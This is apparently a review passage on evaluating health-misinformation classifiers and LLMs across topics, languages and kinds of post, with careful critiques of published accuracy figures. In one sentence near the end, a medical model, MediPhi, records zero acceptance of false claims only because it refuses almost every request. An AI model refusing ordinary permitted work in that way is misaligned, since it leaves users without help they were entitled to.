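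A single train-test split isn't enough to show whether accuracy carries over between topics. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) found that most ways of splitting the COVID-19 dataset CoAID gave nearly every model an F1 above 95%. One harder set-up lowered the scores, but the drop didn't reliably reappear when they re-split the data and retrained the models.

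With an LLM, a team can exclude a topic such as nutrition from the prompt's examples and any tuning, but not from pretraining, which almost certainly covered it. A table of an LLM's accuracy by topic therefore shows where its accuracy is uneven, but is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on a disease that nobody has written about yet.

### Seven language models on public-health claims

Garg and Fetzer compared topics using their 9,088 true-or-false claims from PUBHEALTH. In 2025, they tested seven LLMs: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and four smaller open models (Phi-4, Mistral-7B, Gemma 3 and Llama-3-8B). They left out reasoning models such as o3 because of the cost. They had each model judge each claim three times and used the majority answer.

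The error rate ranged from about 28% for the best models to about 44% for Phi-4. The models did best on COVID-19 and worst on general health. They also did better on claims from Fox News and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) than on claims from Nature abstracts.

These error rates are high compared with a trivial baseline. PUBHEALTH originally had 6,176 true claims and 3,570 false ones, so a program that always answered "true" would be right about 63% of the time. The best models, at about 72%, were only nine points better than that, and Phi-4, at about 56%, was seven points worse. The baseline may differ a little for the 9,088 claims, which are fewer than the original 9,746. Phi-4 may still have caught many of the false claims, which the always-"true" program never does, but overall accuracy doesn't measure that separately.

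The share of false claims in each topic could also affect how the topics rank by accuracy. A model that has 90% recall on false claims and 50% specificity would be 82% accurate on a topic where 80% of claims are false, but 58% accurate on one where 20% are. The first topic would look much easier, although the model's recall and specificity are the same on both. To rule this out, a tester would need recall and specificity for each topic.

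Part of the topic gap may also be a gap between sources, if general-health claims come from scientific abstracts more often than COVID-19 claims do. Garg and Fetzer fit a regression with terms for model, topic and source, but as written, it also gives every claim its own fixed level of difficulty. A claim's topic and source are the same for all seven models, so that fixed level absorbs any effect they have. The regression is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it can't separate the effect of topic from that of source.

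Many of the claims that PUBHEALTH labels "true" are news headlines. A headline about a company's drug trial is hard to confirm from memory, even for a model with extensive medical knowledge. If such headlines are common in the general-health group, errors there are weaker evidence of gaps in medical knowledge than they seem.

### Twenty-one languages, but only true claims

For a second test, Garg and Fetzer had GPT-4o-mini translate 1,975 nutrition and health claims that UK or EU regulators had authorised. The same seven models then judged the claims in 21 languages. Average accuracy was about 97% in English and 98% in Portuguese, but 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. It was also relatively low in Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Turkish. Accuracy tended to be lower in languages whose grammar is less like that of English, and this decline was steepest for Mistral and Phi-4.

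Every claim in this test is true, so a program that always answered "supported" would score 100% in all 21 languages. In Persian, the models rejected about one true claim in nine. That doesn't show whether they would catch false claims, and a model that rejects more claims in Persian might also catch more false ones. In their registers, regulators also list claims they refused to authorise, but Garg and Fetzer excluded these. Adding them would give the test a second class, though a refusal can mean that the evidence was too weak, not that the claim is false.

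Translation errors could also lower the scores. To check for them, the researchers translated every claim back into English and compared it with the original. The average similarity was 0.91, where 1 means identical, and no language fell below 0.87. Gross mistranslation is therefore unlikely, but despite the high average, a few claims could still have an altered dose or negation.

A model can't score well on multiple-choice questions by agreeing with everything, as it can on a test with only true claims. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* tested 13 LLMs on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. The gap is in the same direction as in Garg and Fetzer's test, but 71% of the questions were in English, 13% in Spanish and 16% in Chinese, so the three sets can't be translations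 of one another, and the Chinese questions may have been harder.

Both studies support testing in every language the classifier will serve. I would not use either to predict the size of the gap for a current model.

### Nutrition claims that four models got wrong

*Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Ernie Bot and iFLYTEK Spark on whether they could tell if health claims were true. The 2,708 claims came from Tencent Fact Check, a Chinese fact-checking platform. Accuracy was lowest on claims about food and nutrition. Overall, ChatGPT-4 was the most accurate at 87.3%, Ernie Bot and Spark were within half a percentage point of it, and ChatGPT-3.5 scored 81.8%. Always answering "false" would have scored 75%, because 75% of the claims were false.

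Software sorted the claims into seven topics according to the words in the experts' explanations. For each topic, the researchers counted the claims that all four models misjudged:

| Topic | Misjudged by all four | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Food and maternal-infant nutrition | 18 of 548 | 3.3% |
| Nutritional science and food controversies | 11 of 374 | 2.9% |
| Children's skin health and vision | 12 of 433 | 2.8% |
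| Cancer prevention and vaccines | 8 of 363 | 2.2% |
| Weight control and metabolic health | 6 of 291 | 2.1% |
| Environmental hazards to reproductive health | 4 of 230 | 1.7% |
| Chronic disease and women's health | 7 of 469 | 1.5% |

The two nutrition topics have the highest rates, but the counts are too small to support a ranking. If all seven topics were equally difficult, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 59% of the time, according to a chi-squared test on the table. The 95% confidence interval for the highest rate (2.1% to 5.1%) overlaps the interval for the lowest (0.7% to 3.1%).

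The table also leaves out most of the mistakes. ChatGPT-4 gave 327 wrong answers, and the table counts at most 66 of them. A table of each model's errors by topic, divided into missed false claims and rejected true ones, would use far more of the data and might produce a different order.

All four models accepted the claim that water left over from washing rice can be used for beauty, which the fact-checkers rated false. Tan and colleagues observe that the models often accepted popular beliefs that lack scientific support. Nutrition probably has many such beliefs, so it should be tested separately, but this study doesn't establish that LLMs are worse at judging nutrition claims.

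### Separating the topic from the dataset

A large gap between COVID-19 and mpox appears in Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation*. Their classifier combines DistilBERT, a small transformer, with 27 features for style, stance and persuasion, such as the share of capital letters. They also retrained it without DistilBERT, leaving only the 27 features:

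| Dataset | Accuracy | F1 | F1 without DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID19-FNIR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| CONSTRAINT (COVID-19) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Mpox tweets | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The researchers trained and tested a separate model on each dataset, so this is not an out-of-topic test, and the results don't show how a classifier trained on COVID-19 data would do on mpox posts. They also don't show that mpox is a harder subject, because results can differ as much between two mpox datasets as between an mpox dataset and a COVID-19 one. Sikosana and colleagues cite an earlier system, PoxVerifi, that was about 96% accurate on another mpox dataset. That dataset had only 225 claims, 76% of them true, and they were curated instead of taken from tweets.

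Accuracy also varies between datasets on a single topic, COVID-19. In *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, Wahle, Ashok and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 15 transformers on each of five datasets. The best macro-F1 ranged from 0.96 on CoAID to 0.58 on CMU-MisCov19. The low score is partly due to CMU-MisCov19 having 17 labels. But one of the models, CT-BERT, scored 0.94 on CoAID and 0.40 on COVID19FN, even though both datasets use the labels "true" and "false".

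A fairer comparison of topics would use the same platform, search method, annotators and share of false posts for each. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments*, applied part of this design to stance detection, using equal numbers of supporting and opposing messages about HPV vaccination and heated tobacco. The accuracy of GPT, Gemini and Llama still varied by topic, and also by platform. A team that can't collect matched data can at least compare topics within a single source, such as vaccine and nutrition posts from the same forum.

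### Results for vaccines, cancer and other topics

Recent tests have used real posts about vaccines and about cancer. GPT-4o did better on the Reddit posts about cancer than GPT-5.1 did on the Brazilian WhatsApp messages about vaccines. The topic may not explain the difference, because the tests also used different models, languages, platforms and definitions of misinformation, and the cancer test contained few borderline posts.

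Chatbots answer factual questions about vaccines fairly well. In March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski put 90 multiple-choice questions to four chatbots (*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, 2026). Gemini answered 98% correctly and ChatGPT 86%, with Copilot and DeepSeek in between. In the larger vaccine benchmark, the odds of a correct answer were 1.57 times as high for newer flagship models as for earlier models. On a question that earlier models answer correctly 80% of the time, newer ones would therefore be correct about 86% of the time. Accuracy also varied by vaccine, so even vaccines may be too broad a topic for one score. These tests measure whether a model can answer a clear question, but a classifier also has to recognise a claim that a post only hints at or jokes about.

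Reproductive health appears in two of the topic comparisons, but neither supports a firm conclusion. Garg and Fetzer treat abortion as a separate topic, but their labels for it come from the same mixed corpus. Tan and colleagues' reproductive-health topic has only four shared errors. Neither study treats mental health as a separate topic, so an operator can't use their results to approve a classifier for posts about depression or eating disorders.

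*Disability misinformation on Facebook* (Prazak, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) covers a subject that gets less attention. The researchers manually checked 1,407 posts, many about services for disabled people, from 20 Facebook groups and pages, and compared the results with those of GPT-4o, o1 and the commercial tool Originality.ai. The shares of posts that GPT-4o and o1 rated false didn't differ significantly from the manual shares. This doesn't show that the models classified individual posts correctly, because the researchers only compared shares within each group. If 15 of 100 posts are false, a model that flags 15 accurate posts instead would still match the manual share. With only 20 groups, a real difference in shares could also fail to reach statistical significance.

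### Why some topics might be harder

Researchers have suggested several reasons for differences between topics, and each predicts something that a tester can check.

Thin evidence is an obvious possible explanation for the gap between topics. Research is limited on some of the claims Tan and colleagues mention, such as "Vitamin D supplementation can prevent uterine fibroids". They also had the models grade the quality of evidence behind 52 health items, from very low to high. Agreement with the researchers' grades ranged from a kappa of 0.31 for Spark to 0.58 for ChatGPT-4, so the models were only moderately good at recognising weak evidence. But thin evidence doesn't easily explain Garg and Fetzer's result, because they had removed the claims labelled "mixture" or "unproven" and general health was still the hardest topic. A direct test would have experts grade the evidence for every claim,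 then compare topics using only the claims with strong evidence. If the gap disappeared, thin evidence would be a good explanation for it.

Another suggestion is that models do better on topics that appear more often in their training data. Garg and Fetzer point out that news text is plentiful on the web, while much of *Nature* is behind a paywall. Wahle and colleagues gave RoBERTa extra training on a large collection of COVID-19 research papers before fine-tuning it. Its macro-F1 rose on two of the five datasets (from 0.81 to 0.91 on ReCOVery, for example) and fell on the other three. More text about a topic evidently doesn't guarantee better results, though research papers are a poor match for tweets, and RoBERTa is tiny by current standards. The language results don't fit neatly either. Chinese is among the best-represented languages in training data but scored near the bottom, and Portuguese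 scored higher than English.

Repeated rumours could make a topic easier, since a classifier trained on a rumour only has to recognise it. Sikosana and colleagues offer this as a reason for their near-perfect score on COVID19-FNIR. Their experiment suggests that style matters at least as much, because the classifier still reached an F1 of 0.90 on that dataset without DistilBERT. Some stylistic cues may carry over to other topics. In the WhatsApp vaccine messages, dos Santos and colleagues found that misinformation had nearly three times as many capital letters as other messages and about four times as many emojis. It also used the term "mRNA" more often, but that would be little help with rumours about food. A tester can measure the effect of repetition by grouping posts by rumour and reporting recall separately for rumours that appeared in training and those that didn't.

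The last candidate is changing medical guidance. *Early Detection of Misinformation for Infodemic Management* (Mao, Zhao and Fang, 2024) includes an example from the MM-COVID dataset, an article labelled "fake" that opens by reporting that the CDC now recommends cloth masks in public places where distancing is hard. The CDC did begin recommending this in April 2020, after earlier advising healthy people not to wear masks. Something later in the article may have been false, but a classifier that learned from the opening would learn to flag correct advice.

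Changing guidance can't explain Garg and Fetzer's ranking, in which COVID-19 was the easiest topic despite repeated changes in advice. PUBHEALTH appeared in 2020 and they tested the models in 2025, so the models could draw on five years of later evidence. A model is more likely to be wrong when advice changes after its training ends. Policies can change too, and Prazak and colleagues note that disability policies do so rapidly. A tester can write pairs of claims, one matching the old advice and one matching the new, and date each label. A model that accepts the old claim and rejects the new one is out of date. Posts also need dates, because someone who repeated the official advice on masks in February 2020 was reporting it correctly at the time.

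### Adapting a classifier to a new topic

When a new disease appears, a team may have thousands of posts about it but no labels. Domain adaptation methods use those unlabelled posts, together with labelled material on older topics, to prepare a classifier for the new one. Mao and colleagues distinguish two problems these methods must solve. In covariate shift, the features of the posts change, as when positive words become rarer. In concept shift, the same feature relates differently to whether a post is true. In their data, for example, the share of fake news rose sharply at one frequency of exclamation marks for COVID-19, but hardly varied with that frequency in entertainment news.

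They prove an upper limit on the error that a classifier will make on the new topic. In simplified form:

error on new topic ≤ error on old topics + difference in features + difference in labels between similar items + remainder

The remainder includes the distance between the paired items and the error of the best single classifier for both topics, so the bound can be loose if the topics have little in common.

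The method, DACA, is designed to reduce the first three terms. One part of the network learns to classify the labelled items from the old topics. A second part predicts whether an item comes from an old topic or the new one, while the rest of the network learns to represent items so that this prediction fails. A third part pairs each old item with the most similar new one and trains the classifier to give both the same verdict.

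In the third part, DACA uses its own predictions as labels because the true labels for the new topic are unknown. This can make its predictions for similar items consistent, but DACA cannot detect when a familiar-sounding claim has become true, so someone still has to supply the new facts when guidance changes.

Mao and colleagues trained DACA on labelled entertainment and political news and tested it on 6,067 COVID-19 articles, 22% of them fake. They compared it with eight other adaptation methods, and with a ninth once some COVID-19 labels were available. Each score is an average over 25 runs:

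| Labelled COVID-19 articles | DACA recall | DACA F1 | Best F1 of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.745 | 0.719 | 0.687 |
| 50 | 0.871 | 0.838 | 0.823 |
| 100 | 0.911 | 0.883 | 0.866 |
| 150 | 0.928 | 0.904 | 0.884 |

With no COVID-19 labels, removing the part that deals with concept shift lowered F1 by about 7 points, from 0.719 to 0.650. The first 50 labelled articles raised it by 12 points. A team with a day of expert time would probably gain more from labelling a few dozen posts than from a more elaborate adaptation method, though it could do both.

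The choice of training topic also matters. In another experiment, DACA was trained on one subject area of a Chinese news dataset and tested on 325 COVID-19 articles from the same dataset. F1 was 0.82 after training on other healthcare news, 0.72 after politics, 0.70 after entertainment and 0.67 after military news. Because all the articles came from one dataset, this comparison comes closer than the mpox one to isolating the effect of topic. The amount of data doesn't explain the order, since entertainment had more than twice as many articles as healthcare. The share of fake articles may have contributed, since it ranged from 31% in entertainment to 65% in military news. The result is encouraging for transfer between health topics, but the test covered only news articles and one target disease.

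Operators who use an LLM may not need domain adaptation. DACA beat Mistral-7B, which reached an F1 of 0.63 when asked for a verdict without examples and 0.67 with three labelled examples, but Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models. Operators still need labelled posts on the new topic to test whichever system they choose, and they can't measure its accuracy on posts used to train it. A random sample of 150 articles from this COVID-19 set would contain only about 33 fake ones, too few to estimate recall precisely.

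## Testing the kinds of post that classifiers misread

The same health claim can appear as a boast, a worried question, a joke, or a quotation in a post that corrects it. These posts share most of their words but need different verdicts. A classifier can consistently misjudge one kind of post and still score well overall, so it's worth building a small test set for each kind.

### A test suite of paired posts

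All the examples below are invented.

| Kind of post | Example | Right answer | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal experience | "I gave up gluten in May and my joints haven't hurt since." | No verdict | Flags it as false |
| Question | "Does vitamin B17 really shrink tumours?" | No verdict | Flags it as false |
| Joke | "Ate one salad. Immune to everything now." | Not false | Flags it as false |
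| Correction | "'Vaccines alter your DNA.' No, the mRNA never reaches it." | Not false | Flags it as false |
| True fact, misleading implication | "1,000 older people in our state died within a month of a flu shot." | Depends on the definition of "false" | Judges only the literal statement |
| Long post, one false sentence | Nine sound tips on type 1 diabetes, then "Once your sugar is normal, stop the insulin." | False | Leaves it unflagged |
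| Video | A doctor talks about sunscreen while a caption reads "This causes cancer." | False | Leaves it unflagged |

Each post needs a partner with similar wording but a different correct label. The partner of the DNA correction is the bare claim "Vaccines alter your DNA", and the partner of the diabetes post is the same post without its last sentence. The tester counts a pair as correct only if the classifier labels both posts correctly. If one post in each pair is false, a classifier that flags every post as false gets half the posts right but none of the pairs.

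Fifty pairs of each kind give a rough estimate. If the classifier gets 45 of them right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%. Real posts are better than invented ones, which tend to be tidier. Evaluators should report these results separately from the classifier's overall accuracy, because the mix of posts is artificial.

### Corrections that repeat the false claim

"Vaccines are dangerous" uses a claim, while "Stop telling people vaccines are dangerous" only mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models could tell the two apart. They gave four models misinformation from social media and replies that countered it, some written by ordinary users and some by recruited writers.

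| Model | Corrections wrongly flagged | Misinformation flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on fake news | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 26% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 10% | 92% |

The RoBERTa model flagged nearly everything, including a slightly larger share of the corrections than of the misinformation. A test without corrections would have shown 95% recall but not this problem.

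The GPT models wrongly flagged corrections more often when they contained "vaccine", "mRNA" or "gene therapy", and less often when they contained "fake" or "lies". A post that calmly explains how a vaccine works may therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged than one that angrily calls the rumour a lie. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 25% of corrections with quotation marks, compared with 10% of the rest, but the published statistics imply that there were only about 20 such corrections.

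GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer corrections when the researchers explained the difference between using and mentioning a claim, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step. The share of corrections wrongly flagged fell from 10.2% to 4.2%, while recall on misinformation fell from 92.0% to 89.6%. For 1,000 corrections and 1,000 misinformation posts, that means 60 fewer wrong flags and 24 more misses. Examples alone cut the wrong flags almost as much, to 5.3%, but reduced recall to 86.1%.

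These models are now old, so the rates don't describe current ones, but the test is easy to repeat on a new model. Gligorić and colleagues treated every correction as acceptable by definition, although a correction can itself contain a medical error. A test suite should therefore include a few inaccurate corrections, so that a classifier can't pass by accepting every post that disagrees with a rumour.

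### Patients' stories, questions and jokes

Personal stories are hard to label because some of them also make a medical claim. *Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media* (Fridman, 2025) describes how reviewers labelled such posts on X. They did not count a post as misinformation when a patient with pancreatic cancer wrote that holistic care had "made all the difference", because the patient might have meant relief from symptoms. But the misinformation set includes a post whose writer says that vitamin B17, a discredited remedy found in apricot seeds, has definitely stopped their cancer from spreading. The second writer names a treatment and credits it with an effect on the disease. The suite can use that distinction as a rule, although it doesn't settle how to label the gluten story.

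Questions are common among posts that classifiers flag. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash both flagged 1,730 of the Reddit cancer posts that Pessianzadeh and colleagues collected. The researchers used an LLM to sort these posts by the writer's attitude to the claim. It found that 32% questioned the claim, 29% accepted it and 20% did both. These percentages are approximate, because the best model reached a weighted F1 of only 0.67 on this task, but they suggest that about half of the flagged writers were at least partly questioning the claim. A "false" label would not distinguish a patient asking about B17 from someone selling it.

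Some questions contain a false assumption, and the helpful response is to correct it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tests whether LLMs do this when they answer patients. A second model, GPT-5, scores each answer, giving one point for each false assumption the answer clearly addresses and zero for each one it ignores. A classifier that can only output a label cannot correct an assumption, which is a good reason to let it return no verdict on questions.

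Ordinary content filters can misread questions too, and a platform may run one before its veracity classifier. In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's omni-moderation classified "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence.

Evaluators have to decide how to label jokes before testing a classifier on them. Pessianzadeh and colleagues list satire and parody as a type of misinformation, whereas Fridman's reviewers put sarcastic posts that debunked a claim in the non-misinformation group. A classifier trained under one rule could score lower under the other even if it recognized every joke. Scoring the emotional tone of the words doesn't solve the problem, since Sikosana and colleagues found that such scores could be misleading for sarcasm, quotations and calmly worded reports of bad events.

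### True facts that mislead

The flu-shot post in the table could be accurate and still mislead. Suppose 400,000 older people in the state had the shot, and 3% of people their age die in a typical year. Then 12,000 of them would die in a year, or about 1,000 a month, even without the shot. The number of deaths in the post is therefore normal, but the post suggests that the shot caused them.

A program that checks only the literal statement would leave the post unflagged. This result is correct if "false" means contradicted by evidence, but it is a miss if "false" also covers misleading posts. For each post like this, the suite should store the stated claim ("1,000 people died within a month") and the implied claim ("the shot killed them") and label them separately.

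A good comparison for this post is one that gives the same number of deaths and adds "about as many as in any other month". If the classifier flags both posts, it is probably reacting to the mention of deaths and vaccines together. That would be a problem for doctors and health agencies, who have to discuss side effects openly.

### One false sentence in a long post

A classifier can check a long post sentence by sentence or all at once, and each method has a drawback. Suppose a program checks each sentence, catches 80% of the false ones, wrongly flags 5% of the accurate ones, and flags the whole post if it flags any sentence. If its errors are independent, it will flag 87% of ten-sentence posts with one false sentence, but also 40% of those that are entirely accurate. Judging the whole post at once avoids this build-up of wrong flags, but the model then has to detect one false sentence among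 nine accurate ones.

RELIANCE allows a comparison of the two approaches. In January 2025, Balloli and colleagues searched TikTok for 56 questions about pregnancy and the period after birth and took the top six videos for each, 336 in all. Gemini 2.0 Flash transcribed the speech and on-screen text and described the visuals. For each video, three clinicians marked passages of health information and judged whether each passage was accurate and whether it was harmful. The researchers kept only the labels that at least two clinicians agreed on, which left 409 passages.

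| | Share of passages | Share of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 69.9% | 59.4% |
| Harmful | 16.2% | 33.3% |

About 30% of passages were inaccurate, compared with 41% of videos. Neither figure applies to TikTok as a whole, because people see many videos without searching for them.

The researchers tested four LLMs on two tasks. In the first, the model judged a marked passage with the transcript as context. In the second, it decided whether the full transcript contained anything inaccurate or harmful. The last row of the table shows the score a program would get by always answering "accurate" or "not harmful", if the test items had the mix shown above.

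| Accuracy | Inaccuracy, passage | Inaccuracy, video | Harm, passage | Harm, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 84.2% | 89.1% | 85.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 80.3% | 68.4% | 84.7% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.2% | 67.7% | 81.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.2% | 66.9% | 82.5% | 74.4% |
| Always the same answer | 69.9% | 59.4% | 83.8% | 66.7% |

Balloli and colleagues describe the gap between the two tasks as about 15%, which is a relative drop. This figure fits some models much better than others. GPT-4o-mini lost 12.5 percentage points on inaccuracy, or 15.6% of its passage score, while Gemini lost only 3.1.

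Part of the drop may come from the different mix of labels, since a larger share of videos than passages is inaccurate, but this can't explain all of it. Even if GPT-4o-mini's only errors on passages were missed inaccuracies, the same recall and specificity would give about 73% accuracy on videos, and it scored 68%. Whole transcripts do seem to be harder for the model to classify.

Gemini's score of 84.2% is uncertain. All eight video scores correspond to whole numbers out of 133, so the researchers probably scored 133 videos instead of 336. If so, Gemini got 112 right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 89%. The labels are also uncertain, because the clinicians' average agreement on accuracy was 83% for passages but only 68% when the researchers combined the labels for each video. For example, one expert considered hot baths in pregnancy a miscarriage risk, while another thought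 they were fine.

The team also prompted each model for a confidence rating. It describes the models as generally well calibrated, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma-27B having the lowest expected calibration errors and Brier scores. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong on nearly a third of videos, so good calibration doesn't make these models accurate enough to use.

When designing the annotation, Balloli and colleagues tried using LLMs to split transcripts into separate facts, but the extracted facts were sometimes wrong or had lost context from an earlier sentence. They went back to selecting passages by hand. A pipeline that splits posts automatically can make the same errors before fact-checking begins.

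RELIANCE tests long text more directly than it tests video, because the models worked from transcripts. The researchers first checked the transcription on 20 random videos. A test suite for video should add clips in which the speech, caption and images disagree, like the sunscreen example, and run them through the complete system. For long posts, the tester can place the same false sentence at the beginning, middle and end of posts of different lengths and see where recall falls.

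### Inaccurate and harmful as separate labels

RELIANCE classes the advice that eating vegetables will make a baby smarter as inaccurate but harmless, and the claim that a "fertility cocktail" improves fertility as both inaccurate and harmful. A classifier that caught every vegetable claim but missed every fertility cocktail claim could still have respectable recall for inaccuracy. Labelling each test post for both accuracy and harm lets evaluators see when a classifier is missing the harmful claims.

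Accuracy is a particularly poor measure of how well a model detects harm. On passages, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B were less accurate than a program that never labels anything harmful would have been, given the published proportion of harmful passages. Balloli and colleagues observe that most of the models performed better on harm than on inaccuracy, but on passages, some of that advantage arises because harmful passages are rarer than inaccurate ones. Recall on the harmful passages would be more informative.

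Asking whether a passage is harmful seems to produce more reliable labels than asking how harmful it is. The RELIANCE clinicians agreed on 87% of harm labels for passages, or roughly 0.5 after a correction for chance like Cohen's kappa, based on the overall share of harmful passages. Pessianzadeh's cancer experts reached a lower figure, 0.30, when they rated levels of risk, though they were judging different posts.

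Models are a weak substitute for experts in rating risk. In the final expert labels, 58% of the 161 misinformation posts about cancer were low risk. Gemini 3.0 Flash rated only 30% of the 1,730 flagged posts as low risk and 54% as moderate. The flagged posts may have been riskier, but the model agreed poorly with the experts, so it may instead have rated risk too high. An operator who used those ratings to rank a moderation queue would be relying on the model's least reliable output in the study.

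### News text and ordinary users' posts

Many datasets mix posts by news organisations with posts by ordinary people. Belanger's master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Rethinking Misinformation Detection* (2026), separates them. Its dataset has 1,032 claims of up to 300 characters, half from news text and half from users' posts, mostly collected from Bluesky and Truth Social. Each half covers health, politics and war, with 86 true and 86 false claims per topic. This balance is a strength because a program that always gives the same answer would score 50% in every group.

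Belanger tested six open LLMs from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Each model judged every claim twice, once without examples and once with four labelled examples in the prompt. Belanger then used a regression to estimate accuracy for each group, allowing for differences between models and between individual claims.

| Topic and prompt | News text | Users' posts | Gap in points |
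|---|---|---|---|
| Health, no examples | 75.8% | 69.9% | 5.9 |
| Health, four examples | 87.7% | 76.9% | 10.8 |
| Politics, no examples | 74.8% | 69.3% | 5.5 |
| Politics, four examples | 82.3% | 84.9% | −2.6 |
| War, no examples | 74.0% | 65.2% | 8.8 |
| War, four examples | 81.0% | 76.1% | 4.9 |

For health claims, including examples in the prompt improved accuracy on both news and users' posts, but it helped more with news, so the gap widened. With examples, the odds of a correct answer were about half as high for users' health posts as for health news. The thesis's conclusion says that examples narrowed the health gap, which contradicts these estimates.

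Across all topics, the LLMs had higher error rates on users' posts than on news text, for both true and false claims. They wrongly flagged 32% of users' true posts, compared with 27% of true news text, and missed 27% of the false claims in users' posts, compared with 24% in news text. Three fine-tuned BERT-type models also wrongly flagged more of users' true posts (28%, compared with 17% of true news text), but they missed fewer of users' false claims (23%, compared with 27% in news text). These models seem to have been biased towards labelling users' posts false and news text true.

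Belanger attributes the gap to the purpose of the writing. News text is meant to deliver information clearly, while people also post to express feelings and belong to a group, and language models may be better adapted to the news style. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate style, because the two halves also contain different claims. In the regression, claims varied far more in difficulty than models did in ability, so users' health posts may just have made harder claims. A direct test would be to write the same 50 true and 50 false claims in both styles and compare the models' answers.

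Belanger also notes that the study had too little statistical power to detect small differences between topics. The health result justifies reporting the two kinds of text separately, but it isn't precise enough to predict the gap for another classifier.

### Confident wording and missing links

Some classifiers, and many guides for readers, rely on warning signs in the wording. Fridman's team tested such cues on 45,791 posts about unproven cancer therapies, collected from X in 2022 and 2023. Two reviewers labelled 1,064 posts, and a BERT model trained on them labelled the rest. Together they classified 13,046 posts as containing misinformation and 32,745 as not containing it. The BERT labels were 83% accurate in a check of 960 posts. The team also collected 6,782 posts by cancer centres, which it assumed were accurate after checking 100.

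The final list had seven cues. Words of certainty, absolute words such as "never", and numbers were signs of misinformation, while links, hashtags, place names and tentative wording were signs that a post was not misinformation. A model using only these cues was 73% accurate at telling misinformation from cancer centres' posts, but 50% accurate, no better than chance, at telling it from other posts about the same therapies.

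| Cue | Misinformation | Other posts on the therapies | Cancer centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 53% | 60% | 97% |
| Hashtag | 18% | 26% | 64% |
| Number | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Absolute words | 21% | 22% | 9% |
| Words of certainty | 12% | 9% | 3% |

Nearly every post by a cancer centre has a link, so a missing link is good evidence that a cancer centre didn't write the post, but very weak evidence that the post is false. Flagging every post without a link would catch 6,068 of the misinformation posts and wrongly flag 13,154 others, a precision of 32%, compared with 28% for flagging posts at random. Flagging posts that contain words of certainty would be only slightly more precise, at 34%, and would catch only 12% of the misinformation.

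These cues wrongly flag ordinary users who write plainly, such as a survivor who says "Chemo definitely saved my life" and includes no link. They also miss cautiously worded misinformation, such as a post that introduces vitamin B17 as a "potential cancer cure" and tells readers they can listen or not.

Fridman argues that the cues reflect more than the difference between professionals and the public, because professional guidelines encourage health workers to use numbers and assertive language. Errors in the BERT labels could also have hidden a small effect among ordinary posts. Even so, the cues failed in the comparison with ordinary posts, which is closer to a classifier's job. The paper's advice to be wary of confident promises without references is harmless for readers but would be a poor basis for a classifier's verdict.

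### False claims inside a prompt

Omar, Sorin and colleagues ran more than 3.4 million prompts through 20 LLMs (*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026). They used three collections of text: 140 false posts that physicians chose from public forums, hospital discharge notes into which physicians had inserted one false recommendation, and simulated cases. In the basic prompt, the researchers asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated.

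The models accepted the false claim about 32% of the time overall. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports rates of 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for forum posts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* quotes one altered note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

The discharge notes and the forum posts contain different claims, so comparing them does not establish that clinical language fools the models. The forum posts repeat popular health myths that many web pages refute, while the invented advice in a discharge note is new and sits among correct instructions. The experiment also presented the same claims in different ways, which gives better evidence that wording matters. Adding that a senior clinician confirmed the claim made the models more likely to accept it, and adding that many people supported it cut acceptance to about one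 in eight.

All of the prompts carried misinformation, as HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* notes. An acceptance rate therefore measures a classifier's errors only on false claims. The forum result is equivalent to a recall of about 91%, with no measure of specificity. One medical model, MediPhi, recorded 0% acceptance, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would reject sound advice. The models may also distrust any claim that "many people" support, including true ones.

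A model can also accept a claim that it would reject if asked for a verdict. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, gave five LLMs requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other. The models complied up to 100% of the time, even when they were able to identify the mistake. Results improved when the prompts allowed the models to refuse and stressed recalling the facts first. The basic prompt in the *Lancet Digital Health* study included an instruction to look for errors, so the task was closer to classification than summarising a note would be. Models could well accept more false claims without that instruction.

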